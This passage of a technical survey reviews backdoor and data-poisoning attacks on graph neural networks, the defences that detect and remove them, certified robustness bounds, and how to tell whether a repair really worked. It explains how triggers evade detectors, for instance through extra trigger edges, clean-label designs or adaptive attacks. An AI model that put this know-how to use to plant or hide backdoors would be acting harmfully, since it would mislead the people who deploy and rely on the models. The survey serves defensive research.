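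0.95 · ln(0.95/0.05) + 0.05 · ln(0.05/0.95) ≈ 2.65

to the score. About 10 of the 20 rounds will delete that edge, so the node's score is around 26. Now take a clean node with four similar neighbours, whose prediction slips from 95% to 90% in every round. Each round adds only 0.017, for a total of 0.33.

Self-connections have to be removed because they would make clean nodes less stable. If a node's average includes its own features, losing half its neighbours shifts the average towards those features, and the earlier theorem about random deletions no longer applies.

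Clean nodes with few neighbours could be mistaken for poisoned ones, since losing one neighbour out of two can change a prediction without any attack. Zhang and colleagues measured this with 10 rounds of deletion. On Cora, clean nodes with one to three neighbours had an average score of at most 0.66, compared with 12.70 for poisoned nodes. The gap was narrower in networks without homophily. In a small network of web pages from Texas, for example, poisoned nodes averaged 4.10 and clean ones at most 1.48.

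RIGBD then ranks the labelled nodes by score. It takes the top node's label as the target class and goes down the list until it reaches two nodes in a row with other labels. It flags every node above those two. This rule doesn't require an estimate of how many nodes the attacker poisoned, and it flags few nodes on a clean graph, where unstable nodes come from many classes. On six clean networks, RIGBD lowered accuracy by at most 0.6 points.

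The last step trains a new model to minimise

Σ_flagged log p_t(v) + Σ_others ℓ(v)

where p_t is the probability of the target class and ℓ is the ordinary classification loss. The first sum pushes the model away from the target class whenever the trigger is present. The flagged nodes carry the real trigger, so they supply the gradient that fine-tuning on clean examples lacks.

In the main tests, RIGBD's clean accuracy was never more than 1.1 points below that of an undefended GCN. Ten rounds of RIGBD on the large OGB citation network took 0.09 seconds, while testing every edge separately took 43 seconds.

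An attacker can make the search harder by attaching the trigger with more edges, because a round that leaves one of them in place may not change the prediction. With two edges, a round deletes both with probability ¼, and the chance that this never happens in 20 rounds is 0.3%. With five edges, the chance that no round deletes them all is about 53%. The defender could respond by deleting 90% of the edges each round, which brings that chance close to zero, and RIGBD's recall fell only slightly at that rate. The paper tests only one and two edges, so the effect of using more has been calculated but not tested.

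Clean-label attacks are a more basic problem. If a poisoned node belongs to the target class, its clean neighbours support the same prediction, so deleting the trigger may change the prediction little. RIGBD would then train any nodes it did flag away from their correct label. It also has nothing to delete when the trigger consists of changes to a node's own features.

### When the defender finds only some of the poison

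A defender may know of some tampered nodes without using a detector. For instance, a social network might have confirmed a few fake accounts and suspect there are more. Corrective unlearning aims to remove the effect of the whole attack when only part of the tampered data is known. RIGBD's experiments give useful evidence on this problem because its detector misses some tampered nodes.

In one test on the OGB network, Zhang and colleagues deliberately weakened the search by limiting it to two rounds, each deleting 10% of the edges. It found only 17.4% of the nodes poisoned by DPGBA. Deleting those nodes and training normally left an ASR of about 80%, because the model still learned the backdoor from the remaining poisoned nodes. Training the model not to predict the target class on the nodes the search had found gave an ASR of 1.86%.

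They attribute this to the search finding the most effective triggers first. Chance may be a better explanation in this test. The probability that two such rounds delete a given trigger edge at least once is 1 − 0.9², or 19%, which is very close to the share of nodes found. The flagged nodes were therefore probably close to a random sample of the poisoned ones. This is more encouraging for a defender who learns of fake accounts by accident, because it suggests that the known examples need not be those with the most effective triggers.

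RIGBD works because the triggers it misses resemble the ones it finds. This should be true when one generator produced all the triggers. RIGBD is less likely to work against an attack with several target classes and a different trigger for each, because it picks a single target class and trains against only that one.

### Triggers that resemble each other

GTA, UGBA and DPGBA are all meant to make a different trigger for each node. Liu and colleagues found that the triggers are much more alike than clean nodes are. On Cora, almost all of the GTA and DPGBA triggers had the same features, and they had identical numbers of links. UGBA's triggers varied more, but unlike clean nodes, they resembled distant nodes as well as their neighbours.

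Part of the reason may be that a model learns a repeated pattern more easily than a varied one.

Liu and colleagues' defence, SimGuard, uses this similarity in four steps:

1. It clusters the nodes by their features and flags any dense cluster whose members all have nearly the same number of links.
2. It uses an autoencoder to choose a set of nodes that are very probably clean.
3. It scores every node by its average distance from those clean nodes, sorts the scores and flags the nodes above the largest gap. This step is meant for attacks like UGBA, whose triggers do not form a tight cluster.
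4. It trains a detector to separate the flagged nodes from the clean ones, and uses the detector to remove triggers both from the training graph and from new graphs at prediction time.

SimGuard selects its own clean nodes, so the defender doesn't need to supply trusted labels. In tests of four attacks on six networks, the ASR was below 10% in 23 of the 24 cases, and clean accuracy was close to that of a normal GCN. The exception was DPGBA on the photo-sharing network Flickr, where the ASR was 86.08%, barely below the 87.11% without a defence.

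That exception may not be a failure. Liu and colleagues also report a recovery rate of 99.78% for this case, which is the share of attacked nodes that get back the prediction they had before the attack. Both figures can be right only if the model gave the target label to about 86% of those nodes before anyone attached a trigger. Models on Flickr are only about 46% accurate, so it is plausible that this one assigns most nodes to a single large class.

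The recovery rate also exposes a limit of RIGBD. Training against the target class tells the model what a triggered node is not, but does not tell it what the node is. Liu and colleagues derive the expected recovery rate of this kind of training as

(1 − ρ) / (C − 1)

where C is the number of classes and ρ is the share of attacked nodes that already had the target label. The derivation assumes that the trigger dominates the node's representation, so that the model in effect guesses among the other classes.

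On Cora, SimGuard's ASR was 5.78% under three different attacks and its recovery rate was 100%, so ρ should be about 5.78%. With Cora's seven classes, the formula then gives a recovery rate of 15.7%. Liu and colleagues also built an idealised RIGBD that is given the exact set of poisoned nodes, and its recovery rate was 15.86% under both GTA and UGBA. Its ASR was zero, but it misclassified most of the nodes that the attacker had touched. With weaker triggers the assumption fails and recovery is better, at 53% for the random-subgraph attack.

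RIGBD's own results fit this account. On Cora, a clean model gives the target label to 35% of nodes with a DPGBA trigger, but a model repaired by RIGBD does so for only 0.01%. The repaired model has learned to treat the trigger as evidence against the target class, rather than forgetting it.

How much this matters depends on the number of classes. With two classes, such as "launderer" and "legitimate", moving a disguised launderer out of the target class gives the right answer. With 40 classes, an attacker who only wants a node misclassified would still succeed most of the time.

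SimGuard avoids the problem by removing the trigger from the input, but it has to run its detector on every new graph. It also depends on a similarity in the triggers that current generators produce, which a backdoor does not by definition require. Liu and colleagues report that adaptive attacks did not easily remove this similarity. Attacks that draw on a store of real subgraphs, such as CP-GBA, would be a useful further test.

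### Disagreement between labels and data

When an attacker relabels a node, the new label no longer fits the node's features and links. DShield, from Yu and colleagues, looks for this mismatch by training two models on the poisoned graph. One learns from the labels and so acquires the backdoor. The other uses no labels and learns representations by matching altered copies of the same node and reconstructing features.

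Take a poisoned node and an honest member of the target class. In the labelled model they might be at a distance of 1, because training has pulled both towards the same class. In the unlabelled model they might be at a distance of 9. DShield records the difference, 8. For two honest members of the class the distances might be 2 and 3, a difference of 1. (When the unlabelled distance is the smaller one, DShield records zero.)

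A clean-label attack creates no such mismatch, so DShield adds another measure. It finds which features push the labelled model towards its prediction for each node, compresses this information into a few dimensions and again computes distances. Clean-label triggers made of altered features stand out because the model relies unusually heavily on those features.

DShield combines the two sets of distances and clusters the nodes of each class. It treats the cluster that holds more than half of the class as clean and the other nodes as suspect, which assumes that the attacker controls less than half of the labelled nodes in any class. Every class has some clean outliers, so DShield then estimates which classes have unusually suspicious outliers and treats the suspect nodes in all other classes as clean. The final model trains on the nodes treated as clean, with a penalty for fitting those that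 are still suspect.

The table gives results for a GCN, with 10 poisoned nodes on Cora and 40 on the citation network PubMed. SBA is the random-subgraph attack from 2020, and TRAP uses a surrogate model to build a trigger for each node. The last two attacks in the table leave every label correct.

| Attack | Cora: ASR | Cora: clean accuracy | PubMed: ASR | PubMed: clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
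| GTA | 96.22% → 0.74% | 82.74% → 81.92% | 96.54% → 0.73% | 85.09% → 85.28% |
| UGBA | 97.51% → 1.33% | 83.03% → 82.15% | 93.27% → 2.24% | 85.20% → 84.70% |
| DPGBA | 96.18% → 2.71% | 84.57% → 78.27% | 87.43% → 0.00% | 85.19% → 81.55% |
| SBA | 53.14% → 1.33% | 84.07% → 81.78% | 62.84% → 35.91% | 85.17% → 82.01% |
| TRAP | 19.86% → 13.38% | 84.15% → 82.07% | 48.34% → 45.77% | 85.21% → 82.17% |
| GCBA | 81.74% → 1.11% | 84.74% → 81.18% | 78.86% → 1.91% | 85.30% → 84.24% |
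| PerCBA | 84.87% → 3.41% | 83.18% → 81.63% | 100% → 8.09% | 85.23% → 83.69% |

The ASR that remains for SBA and TRAP on PubMed may have little to do with a backdoor, although it makes the defence look like a failure. For a separate set of attacks, Yu and colleagues also trained models on graphs without triggers and then attached triggers at test time, a control that few papers in this field run. On PubMed, these clean models gave the target label to 38% to 40% of the triggered nodes in four of the five cases. An ASR of 36% or 46% after the defence is close to that.

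DShield failed more clearly on the OGB network. It reduced the attack success rate of GB-FGSM, which uses a single node as its trigger, from 83% to 36%.

Both measures are necessary. Removing the feature reconstruction on PubMed raised UGBA's ASR to 63% but left GCBA's at 1%. Removing the compression of the feature information raised GCBA's ASR to 16%, while UGBA's stayed near zero.

Yu and colleagues tested attacks designed with knowledge of DShield and conclude that they cannot circumvent it. One attack adapts UGBA so that a model trained without labels also represents poisoned nodes as similar to the target class. On Cora, its ASR after the defence was 4%, below the 8% for a clean model. But clean accuracy fell from 84% to 77% on Cora and from 85% to 79% on PubMed, so an attacker who only wanted the defence to reduce accuracy would have had some success.

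DShield also worked against mixtures of attacks with different target classes, because it can mark more than one class as suspicious. When UGBA targeted one class of Cora and another attack targeted a second, DShield reduced the attack success rate from 98% to 0.5%.

The team also adapted the method to graph classification. On PROTEINS, the dataset used in the main fine-tuning experiment, it reduced the ASR of three attacks from at least 99% to between 0% and 4.3%, with accuracy between 71% and 75%, about that of a normal model on this dataset. These figures are not directly comparable with the fine-tuning results because the attacks differ. The results on the other two main datasets provide little evidence, because even the undefended models were less than 40% accurate.

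### Combining several signs

*Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks* (2025) proposes MAD, which removes nodes whose feature values vary the most, edges that join nodes with very different representations, and nodes for which a model trained on the poisoned graph is most confident. For each criterion, it removes the most extreme 3% on Cora and PubMed, and 1% on Flickr and OGB.

MAD reduced the ASR of GTA, UGBA and DPGBA to below 4% on all four networks, usually lowering accuracy by less than a percentage point. It did the same for a clean-label version of UGBA, which leaves the labels correct and had an ASR of 79% to nearly 100% without a defence. None of the three tests involves checking for changed labels, so they apply equally to clean-label attacks.

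Its weakness is the fixed threshold. A defender who removes the top 3% does so even if the graph contains no poison, whereas RIGBD can remove nothing if it detects no poison. In the paper's own experiments, changing a threshold could raise the ASR from under 1% to more than 80%. The paper recommends tuning the thresholds for each dataset, but a real defender can't do this directly because they can't measure the ASR.

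Feature variation alone detects DPGBA, even though its triggers are supposed to be indistinguishable from ordinary nodes. The triggers evade only the kind of detector that DPGBA trained against. MAD and SimGuard each detect a different trace that this training did not remove, but a future attacker could train against those too.

PRAETORIAN, the 2026 defence by Yang and colleagues, tries to escape this cycle by looking for the influence that every attack needs. By the theorem described earlier, this influence comes through single nodes or through the combined effect of several nodes, so PRAETORIAN computes two scores for every node.

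The defence estimates the joint effect by masking a node's features and having an autoencoder reconstruct them from the surrounding nodes. It treats a node that is easy to reconstruct as suspicious, because the node probably belongs to a pattern that occurs many times. The outlier filter does the reverse, removing the nodes that are hardest to reconstruct. Both approaches can work, since GTA's triggers are outliers and DPGBA's are repetitive. The defence estimates the effect of single nodes by masking a node's features and measuring how much the predictions for its neighbours change.

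It then passes the combined scores along the edges, so that nodes attached to a trigger also score highly, and ranks the labelled nodes. It cuts the list at the largest gap within the top 10%, groups the nodes above the cut by label and ignores any group with fewer than five members. Finally, it searches near the remaining nodes for the triggers, removes these nodes and the triggers from the training graph, and trains the new model to do badly on the attacker's labels for them. An attack that poisoned only three or four nodes would fall below the five-node minimum, though it might also be too small to work.

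On four networks, PRAETORIAN identified poisoned nodes with 98.5% precision and 94.6% recall. The attack success rate (ASR) averaged 0.55%, and clean accuracy fell by 0.62 points. Attackers who knew the method could still reach an ASR of 80% or more on Cora when edges and nodes were disrupted at random, but they had to add many trigger nodes, which visibly changed the graph and usually lowered accuracy.

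The clean-label attacks that Yang and colleagues tried reached an ASR of at most 18.1%. Some of that may be ordinary error, since guessing at random among Cora's seven classes would give about 14%. The result is still somewhat surprising, because the unlearning step trains the model away from labels that are correct in a clean-label attack. With only a few dozen such nodes among thousands, the damage may be too small to notice.

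### Conflicting results for the same defence

Four of these papers test RIGBD, and their results are hard to reconcile. The table shows the ASR under RIGBD on Cora, with clean accuracy in brackets, as reported in the original RIGBD paper and two of the three later papers.

| Attack | Zhang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues | *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks* |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA | 0.00% (83.70%) | 99.55% (75.92%) | 5.90% (79.40%) |
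| UGBA | 0.01% (84.81%) | 3.11% (78.14%) | 7.20% (80.50%) |
| DPGBA | 0.01% (85.19%) | 0.00% (1.85%) | 12.30% (79.90%) |

An accuracy of 1.85% on seven classes is far worse than guessing. Liu and colleagues also report that RIGBD had a precision of 1.82% and a recall of 100% in this case. If the attack poisoned 10 nodes, as it usually does on Cora, RIGBD must have flagged about 550, which is a fifth of the network plus the 10 poisoned nodes. The same calculation gives a fifth of the network on Citeseer and PubMed. RIGBD had probably flagged every labelled node, which would leave the new model with nothing to learn except to avoid one class.

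The published rule is very unlikely to do this, because it stops at the first two consecutive nodes with labels other than the target, and among 550 nodes from seven classes such a pair would appear early. A fault in the rerun is therefore more likely than a weakness in the method. The size of the attack does not explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues also tested DPGBA with 10 poisoned nodes on Cora and found an ASR of 0.05%.

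Several edge-pruning results in *Sanitizing Backdoored Graph Neural Networks* match those of Zhang and colleagues to the second decimal, for both ASR and accuracy. Yet the experiments differ in the number of poisoned nodes on Cora (10 versus 40) and in the models used (an average over three architectures versus a GCN). Separate runs would almost never agree so exactly, so the later paper probably reused the earlier numbers. If so, its comparison of MAD with pruning uses results from attacks of different sizes.

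Even the same attack varies in strength from paper to paper. Without any defence, DPGBA has an ASR of 91% on Flickr in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 20% in Yu and colleagues' tests. With edge pruning, UGBA has an ASR of 99% on Cora in Zhang and colleagues' tests and 54% in Yu and colleagues' tests.

Yang and colleagues made the most deliberate attempt to compare defences under equal conditions. They tuned the attacks first, then allowed every defence to act only during training. The rival methods, including RIGBD, left an average ASR of at least 20% according to the paper's abstract and at least 35% according to its introduction. The training-only rule makes pruning and outlier removal look weaker than they would be in use, because they can also clean new graphs at prediction time.

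None of these papers compares SimGuard, DShield, MAD and PRAETORIAN with one another, so how they rank is unknown. Each has beaten older methods in its own authors' tests. The results suggest that edge pruning fails against triggers designed to resemble their neighbours, since every team that tested it against UGBA found a high ASR on at least some networks.

### What remains for the owner of a finished model

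Every method in this section cleans the training graph and then trains a new model on it, so none of them can repair a finished model if the supplier kept the training data. However, some of their components need only a model and a new graph, and could work as filters at prediction time.

Edge pruning is the easiest defence to use this way. In Liu and colleagues' tests on new graphs from Cora, it caught 99% of GTA's triggers, although only 14% of the nodes it flagged were triggers. It caught 0.4% of UGBA's triggers. SimGuard's detector is far more accurate, but the defender has to train it on triggers found in the poisoned graph.

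RIGBD's score is more promising, because deleting edges and watching the predictions requires neither labels nor training data. The owner of a backdoored model could apply it to each incoming graph and set aside the nodes whose predictions change the most. PRAETORIAN's measure of a single node's influence would work the same way. However, a finished GCN includes self-connections, which RIGBD removes to keep clean nodes stable, and the owner would need another way to choose the cut-off without training labels. Zhang and colleagues leave defence at prediction time to future work.

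A filter of this kind could also help repair the model. If it caught even a few triggered nodes, the owner would have real examples of the trigger, and could fine-tune the model not to predict the target class on those nodes while using the small clean set to preserve accuracy. GCleaner has to search for a substitute trigger to do this. The OGB experiment, in which under a fifth of the poisoned nodes were enough, suggests that the filter might not need to catch them all. But that experiment trained a new model from scratch, and a model that already has the backdoor may be harder to change.

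## Mathematical guarantees against poisoning

Attackers have designed triggers that evade several graph defences. A robustness certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated budget, such as 10 added nodes, can change a model's prediction for a particular input, however the attack is designed. Certified accuracy at that budget is the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and for which such a proof exists. On graphs, most certified budgets are smaller than the attacks described earlier, and none of the certificates below covers every change that a typical backdoor attack makes.

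### Why a backdoor needs a certificate for both stages

Most certificates for GNNs cover every permitted change to the test graph, with the trained model held fixed. A poisoning certificate instead covers every permitted change to the training data for a fixed test input, assuming that the victim trains on the altered data.

Neither is enough against a backdoor. In the notation used earlier, a poisoning certificate guarantees that F̃(x) = F(x) for a clean test input x. A well-made backdoored model meets that condition anyway. The victim needs the stronger guarantee

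F̃(x ⊕ δ) = F(x)

for every poisoned training set and every trigger within the budget. Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Robustness of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, listed 16 certificates for poisoning or backdoors, including their own. Four covered backdoors, and only theirs did so for node classification.

### Divide and vote

The simplest poisoning certificates come from splitting the training data among many sub-models and combining their predictions by vote. A hash function turns the content of each training example into a group number, and the defender trains one sub-model on each group. The number depends only on the example, so adding a poisoned example changes only one group. If training on the same data always produces the same sub-model, that example can change at most one vote.

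Suppose 100 sub-models vote 80 to 20. If 29 of the majority change sides, the result is 51 to 49 and the winner stays the same. A thirtieth would produce a tie. In general, if the winner has n_a votes and the runner-up n_b, the number of sub-models that can safely change is

P = ⌊(n_a − n_b − t) / 2⌋

where t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. The guarantee also works in reverse. A defender who has only the poisoned data can count the votes there, and if the attacker affected no more than P sub-models, the clean data would have given the same prediction.

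P can never exceed half the number of sub-models, so a large budget needs many groups, and each group needs enough data to learn from. Image datasets are large enough for this. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a result for CIFAR-10 in which 1,000 sub-models shared 50,000 images and had a certified accuracy of 50% against 392 false labels.

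### Splitting the edges of a graph

Edges make the split harder because, if every sub-model trained on the whole graph with its own share of the labels, message passing could carry one fake node's influence into all of them. PGNNCert, the method introduced in *Deterministic Certification of Graph Neural Networks against Graph Poisoning Attacks* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2025), therefore splits the edges. For node classification, it gives each sub-model every node and every training label, but only some of the edges.

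In the edge-centric version, a hash of an edge's two endpoint IDs determines which sub-model receives it. One added edge affects one sub-model, but an injected node with three edges can affect three. In the 80-to-20 vote, the guarantee covers nine such nodes, which can change 27 votes, but not ten, which can change 30.

The node-centric version treats each edge as two one-way links and gives all of a node's outgoing links to the same sub-model. In every other sub-model, an injected node can receive messages but not send any. It therefore affects only one vote, however many links it has, and the result of the same 80-to-20 vote is guaranteed to hold against up to 29 injected nodes. However, a new edge between two existing nodes can now affect two sub-models, one for each direction.

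This count can also include the trigger that the attacker attaches at test time. Each trigger node could send messages in only one sub-model, so a three-node trigger would affect at most three more votes.

With 50 sub-models, PGNNCert can certify at most 25 changes. Splitting the edges lowered a GCN's ordinary accuracy from 73% to 68% on the citation network Cora-ML and from 86% to 83–85% on Pubmed. The largest loss was on the AIDS dataset of molecules, from 99% to 88% with the edge-centric version. Training time is also multiplied by roughly the number of sub-models, unless the defender trains them in parallel.

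PGNNCert does not cover false labels, because every sub-model trains on every label and one false label could change all the votes. Gosch, Chen and colleagues add that PGNNCert's guarantee for altered features holds only in graph classification, because in node classification every node appears in every sub-model.

They also raise a more basic objection, that a certificate against edge changes is useful only if its certified accuracy is higher than the accuracy of a multilayer perceptron (MLP). An MLP is an ordinary neural network that classifies each node from its own features and ignores edges, so changing the edges can't affect it. In a rerun with Li and colleagues' code and data splits, PGNNCert's certified accuracy stayed below the MLP's accuracy on every network. The published figures are consistent with this on Cora-ML, where MLPs reach 74%. They are less consistent on Pubmed, where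 Li and colleagues report about 85% for PGNNCert before any attack, while Gosch, Chen and colleagues list 73% for an MLP on their own split.

### Adding back labels and edges

Labels are scarce too. Gosch, Chen and colleagues divided the training labels of Cora-ML among 80 sub-models, which left each with about 10 labels for seven classes. The sub-models' vote was right about 40% of the time, compared with 79% for a single GCN. When they divided the edges instead, using more than about 50 groups left almost no connections in each group.

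The ST-GPA method lets each sub-model make up for missing labels and edges. To add labels, a sub-model first spreads the few it has along the edges to nearby nodes and keeps the 50 most confident guesses per class. It then trains a GNN on these and adds that network's most confident predictions. To add edges, it links pairs of nodes it confidently places in the same class. Each sub-model uses only its own share of the data an attacker could have altered, so a poisoned label or edge still affects only one vote.

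This brought accuracy back to between 70% and 80% in most tests. With the edges divided, accuracy was around 76%, while MLPs, which don't use the graph, reached 68% to 74% on the four main networks. The graph therefore adds only a few points of accuracy for the certificate to protect. The method also relies on homophily. In tests on artificial graphs, it began to help when at least 60% of edges joined nodes of the same class.

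A backdoor attack usually changes both labels and edges, and certifying predictions against both together is the hardest case. The smaller networks allowed only about 10 sub-models, and hardly any predictions on them could be certified against even one poisoned label or edge.

### Treating a wide network as a kernel method

Gosch, Sabanayagam and colleagues instead train a single model on all the data, in an approach called QPCert. The attacker in their setting can change the features of some existing nodes by a small amount δ. In the backdoor version, the attacker can also change the test node's features.

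To prove anything about such an attack, the defender has to know how every permitted change would affect the trained model. Training is normally too complicated for this, but it becomes simpler as a network's layers get wider. In the limit of infinite width, and with a suitable loss, the trained network gives the same predictions as a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier that compares each new example with the training examples. For two classes, its score for test node t is

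f(t) = Σ_i y_i α_i Q(t, i)

Here y_i is the label of training node i, either 1 or −1, and α_i is the node's importance in training. Q is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a small training step on node i would change the output for node t. The sign of the score is the predicted label.

Altered features affect this formula through Q, so the team calculates the lowest and highest value each entry could take. Suppose two training nodes both have an importance of 1. Node 1 has label 1 and a kernel value of 0.8, while node 2 has label −1 and a kernel value of 0.3. The score is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. If the attacker can move each kernel value by 0.2, the worst possible score is 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the predicted label stays the same. If the attacker can move each by 0.3, the score could fall to −0.1, so the prediction can't be certified.

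Poisoning also changes the importances, because the model trains on the altered features. QPCert therefore searches over the kernel values and the importances together, using an optimisation method called mixed-integer linear programming. The search lets each kernel value change independently, which gives the attacker more freedom than a real attacker has. As a result, QPCert never certifies an unsafe prediction, though it may fail to certify some that are safe.

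In tests on a two-class version of Cora-ML, the attacker could alter 10% of the unlabelled nodes, about 120. Nearly all the GNNs had higher certified accuracy than an MLP as long as no feature could change by more than about 0.1. Most GNNs also beat the MLP when the attacker could also alter the test node. GIN and GraphSAGE had the lowest certified accuracy. On artificial graphs, more edges helped against small changes but hurt against large ones. This fits the earlier account of message passing, in which neighbours can either dilute a disturbance or spread it.

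The search becomes slower as the number of labelled nodes grows. The two-class test used only 20 labelled nodes, and certifying one prediction took up to a minute. With all seven classes and 140 labelled nodes, it could take up to 10 hours. The guarantee is exact only for infinitely wide networks. For a real network with layers of width h, the difference from the infinite network's output shrinks in proportion to ln h / √h, so going from 128 units to 10,000 makes it less than five times smaller.

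### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the most common answer, so a small change by an attacker can affect only some of the copies.

Zhang, Jia and colleagues proposed a version for graph classification alongside their 2020 attack. A graph with s pairs of nodes becomes a list of s entries, each recording whether a pair is linked. Each copy keeps z randomly chosen entries and sets the rest to "not linked". If the model gives the winning label to a share p of the copies, changing R entries cannot alter the result as long as

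C(s − R, z) / C(s, z) > 1.5 − p

where C(s, z) is the number of ways to choose z entries from s. The left side is the chance that a copy contains none of the changed entries. In the worst case, every copy that does contain one switches to another label, and the condition ensures that the original label still has more than half the votes. The defender estimates p from a sample, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than with certainty.

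For example, a graph of 40 nodes has 780 pairs of nodes, of which 80 might be linked. If each copy keeps 78 pairs and p is 0.9, the certificate covers four changed pairs. A trigger that rewires the links among eight nodes can change 28 pairs. To cover that many with the same p, each copy could keep at most 13 pairs, which would include only one or two of the 80 links. The main drawback of smoothing is that a classifier would rarely be accurate with so little of the graph left.

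This certificate covers only changes to the test graph. If the model already has a backdoor, the certificate still guarantees that F̃(x ⊕ δ) = F̃(x) for a small enough trigger δ, so adding the trigger does not change the smoothed prediction. However, that prediction may still differ from the one a model without the backdoor would have made.

Smoothing can certify robustness to poisoning if the defender also randomises the training data, but this usually means training many models. *Flexible Noise Based Robustness Certification Against Backdoor Attacks in Graph Neural Networks* (Kato, Meguro and colleagues, 2025) points out that existing methods add the same noise to the whole dataset, which weakens the certificate, and proposes more flexible noise.

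### Certified budgets and real attacks

Li and colleagues report certified accuracy for two sets of protein graphs. The budget is the total number of edges the attacker changes.

| Dataset | Version of PGNNCert | No changes | 5 edges | 10 edges | 15 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEINS | Edge-centric | 74.4% | 51.8% | 26.0% | 0% |
| PROTEINS | Node-centric | 77.8% | 47.4% | 10.2% | 0% |
| DD | Edge-centric | 79.2% | 57.8% | 33.0% | 6.3% |
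| DD | Node-centric | 77.1% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

PGNNCert clearly improves on bagging, an older voting method that reached only 20.5% on PROTEINS with five changed edges. But a model that always predicted the more common label would be right 59.57% of the time, however the edges were changed.

Backdoor attacks on these graphs are also far larger than the budgets in the table. An eight-node random trigger with 80% of its pairs linked has about 22 edges, so poisoning a single graph could exceed the largest budget. Poisoning 5% of the training graphs would require about 28 such triggers.

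The gap is smaller for node classification. PGNNCert with 60 sub-models had a certified accuracy of 58.8% on Cora-ML against 25 changes. Yang and colleagues added 30 fake nodes to attack Cora, a network of similar size, and 1,695 to attack the OGB citation network.

The kinds of change matter as much as their number:

| Certificate | Changes covered | Budget | Changes not covered |
|---|---|---|---|
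| PGNNCert, for node classification | New unlabelled nodes, edges | At most 25 with 50 sub-models | Labels |
| ST-GPA | Labels, edges | At most 40 labels with 80 sub-models, or 400 edges with 800 | New nodes, features |
| QPCert | Small changes to existing features | 10% of unlabelled nodes in one test | New nodes, edges, labels |

UGBA and DPGBA add new nodes and change labels, so none of the three certificates covers them, whatever their size. PGNNCert would cover a clean-label attack that only attaches new nodes, if the attack were small enough. QPCert comes closest to covering attacks that edit a node's own features, but those attacks aren't limited to tiny edits.

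An attack that exceeds the budget may still fail. When Li and colleagues used an existing poisoning attack to make 40 changes to Cora-ML, accuracy fell only from 67.5% to 66.1%. That attack was not a backdoor and was not designed to defeat a vote, so a better one might do more damage.

### Fine-tuning a finished model

None of these certificates proves that fine-tuning on a small clean set removes a backdoor from a finished model. The poisoning certificates compare training on clean data with training on data that differ from it by a limited amount. A supplier who controls the whole training process is not bound by that limit and can choose any weights.

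Plain fine-tuning cannot have a guarantee that holds for all starting weights. In the linear example, only weight decay reduced the trigger weight, and the supplier could have set that weight to 600 instead of 6. A proof would need another assumption, such as a limit on the starting weights or a clean set that partly activates the trigger's units.

Voting doesn't solve the problem either. If the defender fine-tuned 100 copies of the backdoored model, each on a different part of the clean set, all 100 could keep the backdoor and vote for the target class. QPCert assumes that training starts from random weights, but fine-tuning starts from the supplier's trained weights. Training a new model on the clean set alone would rule out the supplier's backdoor, but it would also discard everything useful that the supplier's model had learned.

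The defender does have the fine-tuned model and could try to prove that no small trigger changes its predictions. This requires a test-time certificate, which smoothing can provide without the original training data. *GraphProt* (Yang et al., 2025) offers such a certified defence for graph classifiers. It filters out unusual parts of the incoming graph, samples subgraphs from what remains and takes a majority vote, using only the model's predictions. The paper lists the need for extra fine-tuning as a drawback of other defences, but an owner could combine GraphProt with fine-tuning. The certificate would protect individual predictions against small triggers, but any backdoor that survived fine-tuning would remain in the weights and might still respond to a larger trigger.

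## Tests of whether a removed backdoor is really gone

A low attack success rate (ASR) after a repair shows only that the original trigger no longer works on the inputs tested. The backdoor may still respond to a slightly different trigger, or it may be dormant and return after a little further training. The repair may also have damaged the model so that it rarely predicts the target class, with or without a trigger. Researchers have found evidence of all these problems in image models, and of dormant backdoors in language models. Nobody appears to have retrained a repaired graph neural network to see whether its backdoor returns.

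### Damage that looks like a repair

Suppose a two-class test set has 40 graphs from the target class and 60 from the other class. Model A correctly classifies 12 of the target-class graphs and 58 of the others, while Model B correctly classifies 25 and 45. Both have an accuracy of 70%. If neither model responds to the trigger, A has an ASR of 3% and B has an ASR of 25%. Model A looks like the better repair only because it seldom predicts the target class. Uneven classes, as in PROTEINS, make this effect easier to miss.

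Song, Song and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of damage in image models in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*. They tried six repair methods with 5% clean data. For each method, they kept the version with the highest overall accuracy among those with an ASR of 10% or less, which is the version a paper would normally report. In one case, pruning a CIFAR-100 model lowered overall accuracy by 1.91 points but accuracy on the target class by 52 points. Because CIFAR-100 has 100 equally common classes, the loss on the target class accounts for only about half a point of the overall drop.

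In that case, ASR may have fallen partly because the model avoids the target class. This probably doesn't usually explain a low ASR, because the target class was never the worst affected in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair. Other classes can still lose a lot of accuracy. One repair cut the ASR to 0.05% and raised overall accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost about 25 points. Plain fine-tuning did less damage, but in one CIFAR-100 test the worst-affected class still lost 14 points while overall accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

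To check whether a repair has made the model avoid the target class, a defender can compare its accuracy on each class before and after the repair. This doesn't require knowing the trigger. In a money-laundering detector whose target class is "legitimate", a model that avoids the target class would wrongly flag honest customers.

### Triggers that differ slightly from the original

Some graph backdoors, such as those in the 2020 experiments, respond to a whole type of subgraph, so testing with only the original trigger could miss a backdoor that still responds to a variant of it.

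In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) looked for such variants in repaired image models. They used seven attacks and six repair methods, and searched for small changes to each trigger that would make it work again. FT-SAM, the sharpness-aware form of fine-tuning, had lowered the average ASR to 4.35%. Altered triggers raised it to 95.97% when the attacker could read the model's weights, and to 75.10% when the attacker could only query the model. Neural Attention Distillation, the image method that GraphNAD adapts, left an average ASR of 29.04%, which altered triggers raised to 97.16%.

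Much of this success does not depend on a backdoor, because the same search finds adversarial examples in models never trained on poisoned data. Repaired models are more vulnerable than these clean models, but the difference is much smaller than their ASR alone would imply. Averaged over four combinations of dataset and architecture, altered triggers had an ASR of 79.31% on repaired models and 61.72% on clean ones. On CIFAR-10 with the main architecture, the figures were 93.92% and 85.00%.

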